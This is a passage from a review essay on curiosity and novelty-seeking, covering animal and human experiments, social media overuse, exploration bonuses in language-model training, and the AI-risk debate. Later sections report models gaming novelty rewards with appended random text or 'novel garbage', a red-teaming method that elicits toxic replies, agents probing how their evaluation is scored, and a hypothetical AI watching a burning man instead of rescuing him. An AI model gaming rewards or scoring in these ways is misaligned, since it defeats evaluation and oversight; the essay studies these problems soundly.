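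Researchers also have no agreed way to measure learning progress. *The Curious U* notes that the term covers several different mechanisms. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) propose counting any change in performance, whether for better or worse. They call for new experiments to distinguish between the versions.

### Why the results differ

Players in the monster game learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could easily see whether they were improving. Participants in the maze received no such feedback until they reached a goal, but they could still recognise whether an image was familiar, which is all that novelty-seeking requires.

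The two kinds of randomness also differed. In the random family, the answers were unpredictable, but the monsters varied in only two features and would soon have looked familiar. The random region in the maze was also unpredictable, but it was full of rarely seen pictures. Both sets of results could be right if people lose interest in unpredictable answers but still want to see new pictures.

Instructions probably mattered too. Being told to learn raised the share of guesses spent on the random family from 23% to 37%, and the chance of a better goal drew people into the random region. In both cases, people had a reason to persist and could not be sure that persistence was useless, because an impossible problem can look like a hard one to the person trying to solve it. This explains less about the 4-franc group, who had no such reason to persist.

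These explanations are untested, because the studies differed in many ways at once. A more direct experiment would use one maze with two side regions, one showing familiar images in a random order and the other showing new images that follow a rule people could learn. If researchers also varied whether people had anything left to gain, they could separate the effects of novelty, progress and instructions.

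### Evolution, compulsion and cost

The 2021 maze experiment shows only that novelty can be a useful guide in an environment that researchers built, not that novelty-seeking evolved because it once helped people survive. Evidence for that would have to come from the environments in which the drive evolved, and show that people or animals with a stronger drive did better there. The participants, who were 24 on average, could also have learned to look for new things during their lives, for example from games in which new places usually mean progress.

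The experiment also does not show that the behaviour is compulsive, meaning that people cannot stop when they want to or when continuing harms them. Participants could leave at any time, and their behaviour responded to incentives, since they explored less when they had less to gain. Some of the 4-franc group may simply have enjoyed looking at the pictures.

Extra clicks also took participants time but lost them no money, because everyone who finished received the full value of five goals however long they took. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the random region to endless scrolling on social media, but we can't tell from a few minutes of free clicking in a laboratory whether the same people lose anything by exploring too much elsewhere. The researchers suggest adding penalties for time or actions in future work. If participants were charged for each click, the experiment could measure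 how much money people will give up to see another new image.

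## Compulsive information seeking in everyday life

One common explanation for endless scrolling is that, like the taste for sugar, it is an evolutionary mismatch. The argument has four steps:

1. Where human curiosity evolved, information was scarce and usually useful.
2. The brain therefore came to treat information as rewarding in itself.
3. Phones, feeds and news sites now supply information endlessly and at almost no cost.
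4. People therefore keep seeking it long after it has stopped being useful.

The supply of information has clearly grown. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites an estimate that over 5 billion people use social media, for more than two hours a day on average. The other steps in the argument need evidence. If information is rewarding in itself, people and animals should seek it even when they can't use it. Calling phone use excessive also requires a standard, such as how much users would have chosen in advance or how many children they go on to have.

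### Advance notice of food and water

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two macaques choose between two coloured targets on a screen. Whichever target a monkey chose, it had an equal chance of getting a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later. One colour first brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other brought up a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

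The monkeys might have used the warning to prepare for the water, for example by tensing their cheeks. The researchers therefore ran a second task in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the drink, so the monkeys could choose only whether to find out sooner. Both still preferred to know at once. When the researchers swapped the colours, both monkeys switched their choices.

The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons that they presumed to release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. Such neurons typically fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. The recorded neurons did this for water, and they also fired more at the colour that signalled information than at the colour that did not. This difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. The results are good evidence that the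 brain processes advance information and water partly through the same system, but they do not show that the neurons caused the preference.

Unlike the monkeys, which gave up no water for the information, starlings will give up food for it. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered six birds two options, each with a ten-second wait before the outcome. One gave food 20% of the time and showed immediately whether food was coming. The other gave food 50% of the time but gave no useful signal. The birds chose the informative option on 99.9% of trials, losing 60% of the food they could have had.

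When the researchers cut the chance of food in the informative option to 10%, the birds still chose it, giving up 80% of the available food. At 5%, they chose it about three quarters of the time, though this was not reliably different from chance. They abandoned it only when it never gave food. In a direct choice, they preferred the signal for certain food to the ambiguous ones more than 80% of the time, so they had not misunderstood the signals.

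*Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (Smith, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) found that pigeons also strongly preferred an informative option, even when its signal for food appeared on only 12.5% of trials and the alternative gave food half the time. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds averaged 51.2 food rewards when signals were present and 91.5 when they were absent.

### When the information would have been useful

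Vasconcelos and colleagues think the starlings were following a rule that works in the wild. A predator that sees its prey escape can stop chasing and look for something else. In the laboratory, a bird that learns no food is coming still has to wait out the ten seconds.

Suppose each chase takes t seconds and ends in food with probability p. If the predator learns the outcome immediately and abandons every hopeless chase, it spends time only on the successful ones. Its rate of food per second of chasing is then

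p / (p·t) = 1/t

Without that information, it has to complete every chase, and its rate is p/t. With t = 10, the informative option yields 0.1 items per second whatever p is, while an uninformative option with p = 0.5 yields 0.05. This would explain why the starlings hardly reacted when the researchers halved the chance of food. In the laboratory, though, the informative option with p = 0.2 yields only 0.02 items per second, because the bird can't leave.

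This calculation leaves out the time spent searching between chases, which Vasconcelos and colleagues assume the birds ignore in such choices. If the search takes s seconds, the informative option yields 0.2/(s + 2) and the other 0.5/(s + 10), so the informative option is better only when s is below about 3.3. With longer searches, a bird free to choose would do better with the uninformative option, even if it could use the information. The rule may therefore have been imperfect in the wild too.

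Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards*, suggest that natural selection favoured a bias toward information because information was typically useful. If so, the bias should be stronger when more depends on the information. They tested seven pigeons with two options that always gave food after either a short or a long delay. Only one option signalled which delay was coming. The pigeons chose it 74% of the time when the delays were 10 and 15 seconds, and 88% of the time when they were 5 and 20 seconds. When both delays were 12.5 seconds, the pigeons had no clear preference.

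The signal resolves one bit of uncertainty in both unequal cases, so an agent rewarded for bits of information would value it equally in each. The pigeons did not, which suggests that their interest depends partly on what the information is about, though they may also have found 10 and 15 seconds harder to tell apart. Neither study measured how often wild birds meet information they can use, so the claim about the selection environment remains a plausible hypothesis.

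The appetite for information also has limits. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, hungry birds preferred a shorter wait for food over earlier information. They were indifferent between information and a higher chance of food, though they tended to peck a little less for the information.

### Good news or any news

Perhaps the animals want good news rather than information. A signal that always precedes food becomes attractive by association. If the signal for no food has little effect, an option that sometimes shows the food signal can become attractive overall. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) set out this explanation in *Do goldfish like to be informed?* and point out that it is less convincing when animals give up a lot of food.

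Suppose that, for the starlings, a signal for certain food has value V, an ambiguous signal has value v, and a signal for no food has value zero. If the signal for certain food appears only 10% of the time, the informative option is better only if 0.1·V is greater than v, so V has to be more than ten times v. Yet food is only twice as likely after the signal for certain food as after the ambiguous one.

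Ajuwon and colleagues tested eight goldfish, which learn by association much as birds and mammals do. The fish chose between two options that each gave food half the time after a five-second wait, but only one option signalled the outcome. Each fish made more than 500 choices and learned to distinguish the signals, but as a group they showed no preference for information. This suggests that learning by association is not enough to produce the preference, and is consistent with some species having evolved a separate drive for information.

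However, this is a single study of eight fish, and they had a shorter wait than the starlings. Waiting time matters because Vasconcelos and colleagues found that starlings did not favour the lean option when its signal appeared just before the outcome. For now, the evidence that some birds and mammals seek information they cannot use is much stronger than the evidence about why they do.

Feeds also provide a different kind of information from these experiments. The animals learned about food or water they were about to receive. Checking whether a message has arrived is fairly similar, but reading about a celebrity's divorce is not. To extend the argument to that kind of content, we need evidence that people value novelty in general.

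### Four pence for a new picture

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), Wittmann, Daw and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 adults as they repeatedly chose one of four landscape photographs. Each photograph had its own fixed chance of paying £1, which participants could learn only by choosing it. The researchers replaced photographs from time to time. Participants had seen half of the replacements beforehand without learning what they paid, so the completely new replacements were no more promising or uncertain than the familiar ones.

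People nevertheless tried new photographs more readily. Wittmann and colleagues fitted a model in which a person's estimate Q of a photograph's value changes after each choice according to

Q ← Q + ν·(r − Q)

where r is the payment and ν sets the speed of learning. The model fitted best when new photographs started with a value of 41 pence and familiar ones with 37, a novelty bonus of about 4 pence. Activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, also tracked the bonus. The bonus varied widely, and some participants had a negative one, meaning that they preferred familiar pictures.

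The four-pence bonus is modest and fades with experience. With ν = 0.2, choosing the same photograph five times would reduce it to about 1.3 pence. But a feed rarely shows the same item five times, so if people value new posts in the same way, each post brings a new bonus.

Wittmann and colleagues suggest that the brain uses novelty as a shortcut for uncertainty, because unfamiliar things in nature are usually uncertain and may prove valuable. The shortcut can mislead people when a manufacturer puts the same product in new packaging. A feed could also exploit it by showing new but uninformative pictures. The right amount of novelty-seeking also depends on how dangerous unexplored options are. Rats, for example, avoid unfamiliar food because it could make them ill.

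Novelty may also make people quicker to act. In *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward*, by Koster, Seow and colleagues (2016), 60 people pressed a button about 14 milliseconds faster after a new image than after a familiar one. An effect this small can't explain hours of scrolling on its own.

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) provides stronger evidence, from four experiments, that curiosity can lead people to expose themselves to unpleasant things, including electric shocks, for no apparent benefit. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* describes one design, in which 54 students saw a pile of pens, supposedly left over from another experiment. Half the pens gave a shock when clicked. The researchers told 27 students which pens these were, and told the other 27 only that some pens were electrified.

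A student who didn't know which pens gave shocks could avoid every shock by leaving the pens alone, so knowing had no obvious use. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than people who had known from the start. These experiments show that curiosity can override a mild deterrent when an answer is one click away. Showing that people keep clicking for months would require evidence from outside the laboratory.

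### Posting for likes

Evidence from real platforms often concerns approval more than information. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They asked whether likes affect people's posting the way food affects a rat's lever pressing.

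Their model balances two costs. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing the likes that another post would have brought. As a simple illustration, suppose the effort cost is C/τ, where τ is the time between posts, and the cost of waiting is R̄·τ, where R̄ is the average rate of likes. The total is smallest when

τ = √(C/R̄)

so a user who starts getting likes four times as fast should post twice as often.

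People posted sooner when likes had been more plentiful. On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18% shorter when the estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low, a difference of about eight hours. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter. For about 70% of Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. But one group of users across the four sites hardly responded to likes.

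Likes and posting could rise together for other reasons, such as a holiday that supplies good photographs. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted humorous images for 25 minutes and received either 0 to 9 or 10 to 19 likes per post. The average gap between posts was 10.9% longer when people received fewer likes. This confirms that likes affect posting, though much less than the simple formula would predict for such a large change in likes.

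The study does not show that anyone posts too much, because people also learn from reward in ordinary behavior, such as returning to a good restaurant. It also does not show that novelty keeps people on the platforms, since the reward was approval and the researchers measured posting, not scrolling. The desire for approval could also be an evolutionary mismatch, but a different one from the desire for novelty. The two can work together, as when someone opens an app to check for likes and stays to read the feed.

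### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that tested whether people use social media more than they want to. An app on each participant's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered some randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This persistence suggests a habit, in which using the apps now increases the desire to use them later.

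The researchers told participants about the payments three weeks in advance. People who understood their habit could have cut down early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants barely did so, although they correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. People seem able to know about a habit without taking it into account when they decide what to do.

In another randomised part of the experiment, participants could set daily time limits for each app. They had no financial incentive to do so, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them in place to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits. Someone who could stop at the intended time would have little reason to pay for this.

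Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less, if they had no problems with self-control. The limits directly removed 22 of those minutes. In the model, the other 26 come from habit, because each minute of unwanted use increases later use. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and how quickly habits fade.

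Individual effects also vary widely around the average. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The sample was not representative, since the researchers recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and then guided them through setting limits. When they adjusted the sample to resemble the national population, the estimated effect increased.

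This is the best evidence here that some people use feeds for longer than they would choose in advance. It does not show which appetite is responsible, because they might have spent those 22 minutes on news, messages from friends, films or checking for likes.

### Whether "addiction" is the right word

The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, lists gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not include social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define it. Symptom checklists can make it look extremely common. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of "moderate" addiction, but the signs included checking the phone immediately on waking and using it to relax before sleep. Only 19% thought their phone made their life worse.

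Allcott and colleagues argue that economists can measure addiction without a diagnosis. They define it as habit combined with a self-control problem, in which people use more of something than they would have chosen in advance. The definition is clear and testable, but broad. People in the same study also reported exercising too little and saving too little for retirement, and few would call a failure to save an addiction.

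The word also suggests that people can't stop. In this experiment, an incentive of $2.50 an hour reduced average use by more than a third. Smokers respond to prices too, so this does not rule out addiction, but it fits poorly with the idea that most users are helpless. "Overuse" describes the average participant better. A stronger word may be justified for the minority with more than 100 unwanted minutes a day, especially if their use persists despite serious harm.

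### Small average harms and missing evidence on fitness

The effects on well-being are small on average. Payments to reduce use raised a combined measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.04. Participants concentrated better and were less distracted, but neither treatment significantly changed their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. A 2025 trial in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks found an improvement of about 0.05 standard deviations. If well-being follows a bell curve, this would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

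Small average effects may hide greater harm to heavy users. The trials lasted six weeks or less, which may be too short to reveal slow effects, and children may respond differently from the adults who took part. Allcott and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 as evidence that restricting phones in schools can improve pupils' well-being or academic performance. But a school ban removes games and messages as well as feeds, so any benefit may not be due to less exposure to information.

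People can overuse a platform and still benefit from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms provide benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. However, some of that measured benefit may come from users not wanting to be left out. They cite 2025 work by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that the overall effect on welfare is negative once the harm to non-users is included. A person could keep scrolling because their friends do, even without a strong appetite for information.

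None of this measures reproductive fitness, the standard for any evolutionary claim that the appetite has become maladaptive. To test such a claim, researchers would have to follow people for decades and count their children, while separating the effect of feeds from the effects of income, education and the wish for a family. Scrolling might lead people to have fewer children, but social media might also help them meet partners.

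The bird experiments come closer to showing a loss of fitness, because food directly affects survival. A wild starling that gave up 80% of its food would probably not live long, but these birds were in cages, where researchers controlled their choices and kept them alive. None of these studies shows that a news feed is a curiosity trap in the sense of reducing fitness, but the 2020 experiment gives good evidence that it can be one for some people when judged by what they would choose in advance.

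### A television that adapts to its viewer

Unlike the random noise on a noisy TV, a feed changes in response to the people watching it. Platforms continually adjust their feeds through A/B testing, in which they show different versions to different users and compare the results. A platform that keeps whichever version holds attention longer is running an optimisation process with users' attention as the score.

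A small increase in the chance that a user keeps watching can make a session much longer. Suppose a user watches one clip and then has a probability q of continuing after each clip. The expected number of clips is 1/(1 − q), which is 10 when q = 0.90. If testing raises q to 0.95, the expected number doubles to 20.

Improving the drive is also less effective against this trap, because a feed can change in response. A drive that ignores noise is enough to escape a source of noise, but if an agent lost interest in random pictures, a platform that tested its content on that agent would soon show it something else, such as easily learned trivia.

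People also spend longer on things they enjoy and value, so holding attention is not always harmful. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that make people want to allow themselves more time in future from features that make them want to restrict it. The 2020 experiment did not vary how platforms chose what to show, so we can't infer from it how much of the overuse comes from tuning feeds to hold attention. It also took place before much of the growth in short video. A direct test would randomly assign people to a feed tuned for attention or to one in date order, then compare how much they would pay for limits on each.

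Courts and legislatures have begun to act. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. New York's SAFE for Kids Act prohibits platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to users under 18 without parental consent.

Users can also set time limits to replace some of the stopping points that an endless feed removes, such as the bottom of a page. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could extend their limits immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not extend them at all. A short wait might be enough if the temptation passes quickly, and it still lets people use an app when they need it. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let the user override a limit immediately.

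## Novelty rewards in the training of language models

A language model learning to solve maths problems has the same difficulty as a robot that is rewarded for lifting objects but almost never lifts one, because it earns reward only for successes it happens to produce. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual method for reasoning tasks, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the solutions that succeeded.

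A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution with the others in its group. If solution i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If only one answer in a group of four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

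Training also tends to make the attempts more alike. The model's choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) becomes steadily more predictable, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces this mainly to tokens with positive advantage, so the model narrows its choices largely because it is rewarded for success. This kind of training can reinforce only what the model samples, as Punjwani and Goldblum point out in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026). Exploration bonuses are meant to keep it sampling new things. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists 14 earlier attempts to add exploration, including entropy bonuses and random network distillation.

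### A bonus for surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, first tried counting how often the model had produced each kind of solution. They converted every solution into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most solutions landed in the same few cells or their neighbours, so hardly anything counted as new. They turned instead to how improbable the model itself finds a solution:

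B = −(1/T) · Σₜ log π(oₜ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁, q)

Here q is the problem, oₜ is the t-th of the solution's T tokens, and π is the probability the model gave that token. B is the surprisal from the television experiment, averaged over tokens, but the model now predicts its own writing instead of a picture from outside. The exponential of B is the perplexity, so the researchers call this a perplexity bonus. They add it to the task reward r with a cap:

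r_total = r + ω·min( |r|/κ, α·B )

The factor α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that usually shrinks during training. With ω = α = 1 and κ = 4, a solution whose tokens each had probability 0.9 has B ≈ 0.11, and one whose tokens each had probability 0.7 has B ≈ 0.36, which the cap cuts to 0.25. The two solutions earn 1.11 and 1.25 if correct, and −0.89 and −0.75 if wrong. The bonus therefore gives unusual correct solutions the highest reward and confident wrong ones the lowest.

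The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems. The table gives its average accuracy on four sets of test problems under different schedules for ω.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a bonus | 48.2% |
| With a constant bonus | 48.2% |
| With a bonus that shrinks in a straight line | 48.7% |
| With a bonus that shrinks along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
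| With a strong early bonus, then none | 50.6% |

The bonus raised accuracy modestly, by 2.5 percentage points on each of two recent sets from AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year. That is less than one extra problem per set. The bonus had a larger effect on variety. On the 2024 set, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. A constant bonus produced no average gain, and the model's entropy kept fluctuating. This looks like a mistuned drive, whose strength suits early training but wastes effort later.

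Dai and colleagues tested a second bonus with PPO, which uses a separate network, the critic, to estimate from a half-written solution how much reward the finished solution will earn. They gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random sample of the data, and rewarded the model where the heads disagreed. Average accuracy was 46.5% with ordinary PPO, 46.6% with two heads and 48.5% with four, and increasing the number of heads from four to sixteen added almost nothing.

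This bonus resembles the disagreement bonus of Plan2Explore, but it is based on differences between the heads' predictions of task reward, so the model gains nothing by exploring a subject for which every head predicts no reward. The bonus also fell during training as the predictions converged.

### Gibberish in place of the television

A language model can generate improbable text itself, without a television to supply the noise. If a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens chose every token uniformly at random, B would be log 100,000 ≈ 11.5, about a hundred times its value for the confident solution above. Practice would not reduce B, just as it does not make a fair coin more predictable.

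The cap in the CDE formula is meant to stop the model from sacrificing quality for novelty. But if the bonus is added before GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, normalization can undo the cap. Suppose all four solutions are wrong, three earn a bonus of 0.10 and the oddest earns 0.25. Their rewards are −0.90, −0.90, −0.90 and −0.75. After normalization, the oddest wrong answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would have without the bonus. Reducing ω does not help, because it scales all four bonuses equally and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling.

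This follows from the two formulas, but only an experiment could show how much it matters in practice. The program can easily avoid the problem by skipping groups in which every answer is wrong, or by scoring wrong answers as 0, which also makes the cap zero. *ExTra* (2026) adds its novelty bonus after normalization, and only to correct answers.

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write prompts that would make another produce toxic text. Ordinary reinforcement learning found a few prompts that worked and repeated them, so the researchers rewarded prompts that differed from all earlier ones in wording and meaning, and added an entropy bonus. To guard against gibberish, they kept a standard penalty for straying too far from the predictions of an ordinary language model. The entropy bonus works against this penalty,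 so the result depends on the balance between them. The researchers say that the weight on novelty needs tuning and may depend on the model and the task.

Red teaming with a novelty reward found more varied prompts than the alternatives without being less effective. Novelty suited this task because red teaming aims to find as many different failures as possible. The entropy bonus alone barely increased variety, which suggests that randomness is a poor substitute for a record of what the model has already tried.

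The method also found 196 prompts that led LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies, to give replies that a classifier rated as toxic. The four replies printed in the body of the paper are strange but mostly polite. In one, which the classifier rated 85% likely to be toxic, the model tells the user that children cannot support their parents. A search for novel successes will also find cases that the scorer misjudges in new ways.

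In later work on reasoning, Punjwani and Goldblum found that a novelty bonus for every solution made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward by writing "novel garbage". They restricted the bonus to correct solutions, so that no wrong solution could earn more than a correct one. Other groups adopted the same rule. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the bonus to 20% of the largest task reward, and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) adds a cap and a shrinking weight. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a quality threshold for the bonus and deducts reward for excessive length, the wrong language or broken formatting.

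Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, rewarded groups of responses for differing in meaning. Their measure of diversity for two responses is 1 − c², where c is the similarity between the responses' meanings, so it is 0 for identical meanings and 1 for unrelated ones. When they combined this reward with a check on the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which the check did not cover. They replaced the check with a reward model, a network that scores the quality of the whole response.

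The random text was a mild curiosity trap, because the model still solved the problem before producing it. The flaw was latent in the diversity measure, which could not distinguish a new solution method from noise added after an old one.

### Damage that the reward cannot detect

Even a novelty bonus that produces correct answers may harm the model in other ways. Punjwani and Goldblum trained a model on maths with a novelty bonus in its reward. Its answers became more varied, but it did slightly worse at maths than a model trained the same way without the bonus, and its general knowledge fell below that of the starting model. They argue that a maths reward covers only a small part of what the model knows. A model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn full marks, so the reward would not correct the loss.

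One method uses a novelty bonus to train an explorer model, but not the model intended for use. The bonus comes from random network distillation applied to the explorer's internal activity. A filter keeps only solutions that are correct, finish within a length limit and contain no repetitive loops, then selects the shortest for each problem. The model intended for use, a separate student, learns from at most 500 of these solutions and then continues training on correctness alone.

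After 200 training steps for the explorer and 100 for the student, the student beat a model that had trained for 1,200 steps without a bonus. The explorer could become much more erratic without harming the student. Punjwani and Goldblum tested three models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether the advantage holds for much larger ones.

### Paying for randomness

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability across possible next tokens. It ignores whether those tokens make sense, which is a serious weakness with a large vocabulary. Suppose the model gives 99% of the probability to one token. If the other 1% goes to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is about 0.06 nats. If it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense in that position, the entropy is about 0.17 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large. At that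 1% rate, a 1,000-token solution would contain ten stray tokens on average.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that entropy bonuses bring little benefit in training language models. It proposes calculating entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusting the bonus's weight automatically. In *What Broke & Why*, a self-published account of training on one or a few processors, Verma (2026) reports finding no stable setting for a bonus, with entropy either collapsing or exploding. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is consistent with the fluctuations under CDE's constant bonus.

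Entropy is also a poor guide to how well a model reasons. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared training methods on a 3-billion-parameter model and found that one of the most accurate methods ended with some of the lowest entropy. Another method preserved more entropy late in training but was not the most accurate.

Entropy can also explode without a bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) presents such explosions as a general pattern in training agents on household, shopping and search tasks. Entropy rose sharply after reward levelled off, and in one shopping run the reward then dropped abruptly. To attribute instability to a bonus, researchers need to compare the run with an otherwise identical one without the bonus.

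### Sampling and curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) argues that most of these bonuses should not be called curiosity. It sets out four requirements for a curious agent and suggests a behavioural test for each.

| Ingredient | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and compare it with the result |
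| Its predictions improve through interaction | Check that errors on new cases fall by more than those of an agent that did not see the same observations |
| It acts in order to learn | Offer actions of similar value for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when its intrinsic signal is off |
| It retains what it has learned | Clear its immediate context and check that its predictions stay accurate, then clear its stored memory too and check that they do not |

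An agent that is not given a subject must choose what to investigate. People still set the overall problem for systems such as The AI Scientist, which generates and tests research hypotheses.

CDE's perplexity bonus fails these criteria from the start, because it measures how improbable the model's own text is and involves no prediction about an environment. Amayuelas and colleagues make the same objection to *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), whose curiosity reward also favours improbable reasoning and needs a penalty to stop a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating it. The objection applies less well to CDE's other bonus, because the critic predicts how the checking program will score a solution, which is at least outside the text, though it does so only during training.

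Agents that use tools come closer. A coding agent can run a program, see it fail, and predict the next run better because the error message is now in its context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such learning from context may supply the first two ingredients, even though the model's weights stay fixed. An agent that also keeps notes it can read after its context is cleared might pass the fourth test.

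The third ingredient is the hardest to find. A coding agent may add a line that prints a variable's value, but it does so to fix a bug, and it has no separate intrinsic signal for researchers to switch off. For systems whose workings are hidden, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. They think a few experimental systems do have all four ingredients. One is WorldLLM, which keeps a list of hypotheses in plain language, chooses actions to test them without any task reward, and revises them based on the results.

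An agent that meets the criteria of the stricter definition can still fall into curiosity traps. WorldLLM worked best when its reward was prediction error, the same signal that draws agents to a noisy TV. A version based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. A bonus that fails the criteria is not necessarily safe either, as the random text after correct answers shows. The stricter definition is more useful for judging a finished model. A perplexity bonus stops when training stops, and a habit of giving varied answers is not evidence that the model seeks information for its own sake.

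A search for information that could raise a score is not evidence of an intrinsic drive. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents in a July incident at OpenAI seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation's scoring worked. An agent with no curiosity would still have reason to seek that information if it expected a better score from it. Evidence of an intrinsic drive would have to look more like the experiment in which macaques chose to learn early about a drink they could do nothing to change. To test a language model, researchers could offer it information that has no bearing on the score, deduct a small part of the score for viewing it, and see whether the model still chooses to view it.

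## Whether an advanced AI would keep a curiosity drive, and with what risk

People who consider advanced AI dangerous have conducted much of the debate over whether it would seek information for its own sake or only as a means to other goals. They include Steven Byrnes, who researches AI that learns somewhat like a brain, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of the three thinks curiosity would make an AI safe.

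### Why Byrnes expects curiosity

Byrnes compares human evolution to an outer loop that searched over brain structures, learning settings and reward functions. If people ran a similar search on computers and it produced an AI as capable as a human, he would strongly expect the AI's reward function to include a curiosity term. Such a term is simple and useful, engineers already use one for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and he thinks animals much simpler than humans have an innate curiosity drive.

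But he expects engineers to build advanced AI by writing the reward function themselves instead. He thinks they will include curiosity because they will find that training in a complex environment fails without it. His prediction therefore depends on curiosity being useful in training, and doesn't require anyone to run the search.

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive would make an AI less safe. He imagines an AI that cares about a man's welfare but is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire. If the man's house catches fire, the AI's curiosity gives it a reason to watch instead of rescuing him.

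An AI that maximizes the usual sum of rewards, r_task + β·r_int, could watch someone in danger instead of rescuing them. Suppose the rescue is worth 10 in task reward and watching would bring 30 units of intrinsic reward. With β = 0.1, watching is worth 3, so the AI attempts the rescue. With β = 0.5, watching is worth 15, so it keeps watching. Even with β = 0.1, a scene that offered 200 units of intrinsic reward would be worth 20 and outweigh the rescue. Engineers who had tuned β on less interesting scenes would not have seen this failure.

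Byrnes finds it plausible that once an AI is intelligent enough to reflect on its own thinking, engineers could turn off its curiosity drive without making it less capable. People sometimes seek information they aren't curious about, as when someone reads a very boring book because it will help them do something they care about. Similarly, a chess program doesn't need a drive to protect its queen, because it can learn or work out when losing the queen would lead to defeat.

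### Calculating what information is worth

Soares distinguishes curiosity from what it makes people do. An AI that achieves difficult things will probably have to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it can explain the surprise. That does not mean it must feel curious as people do, or value discovery as an end in itself.

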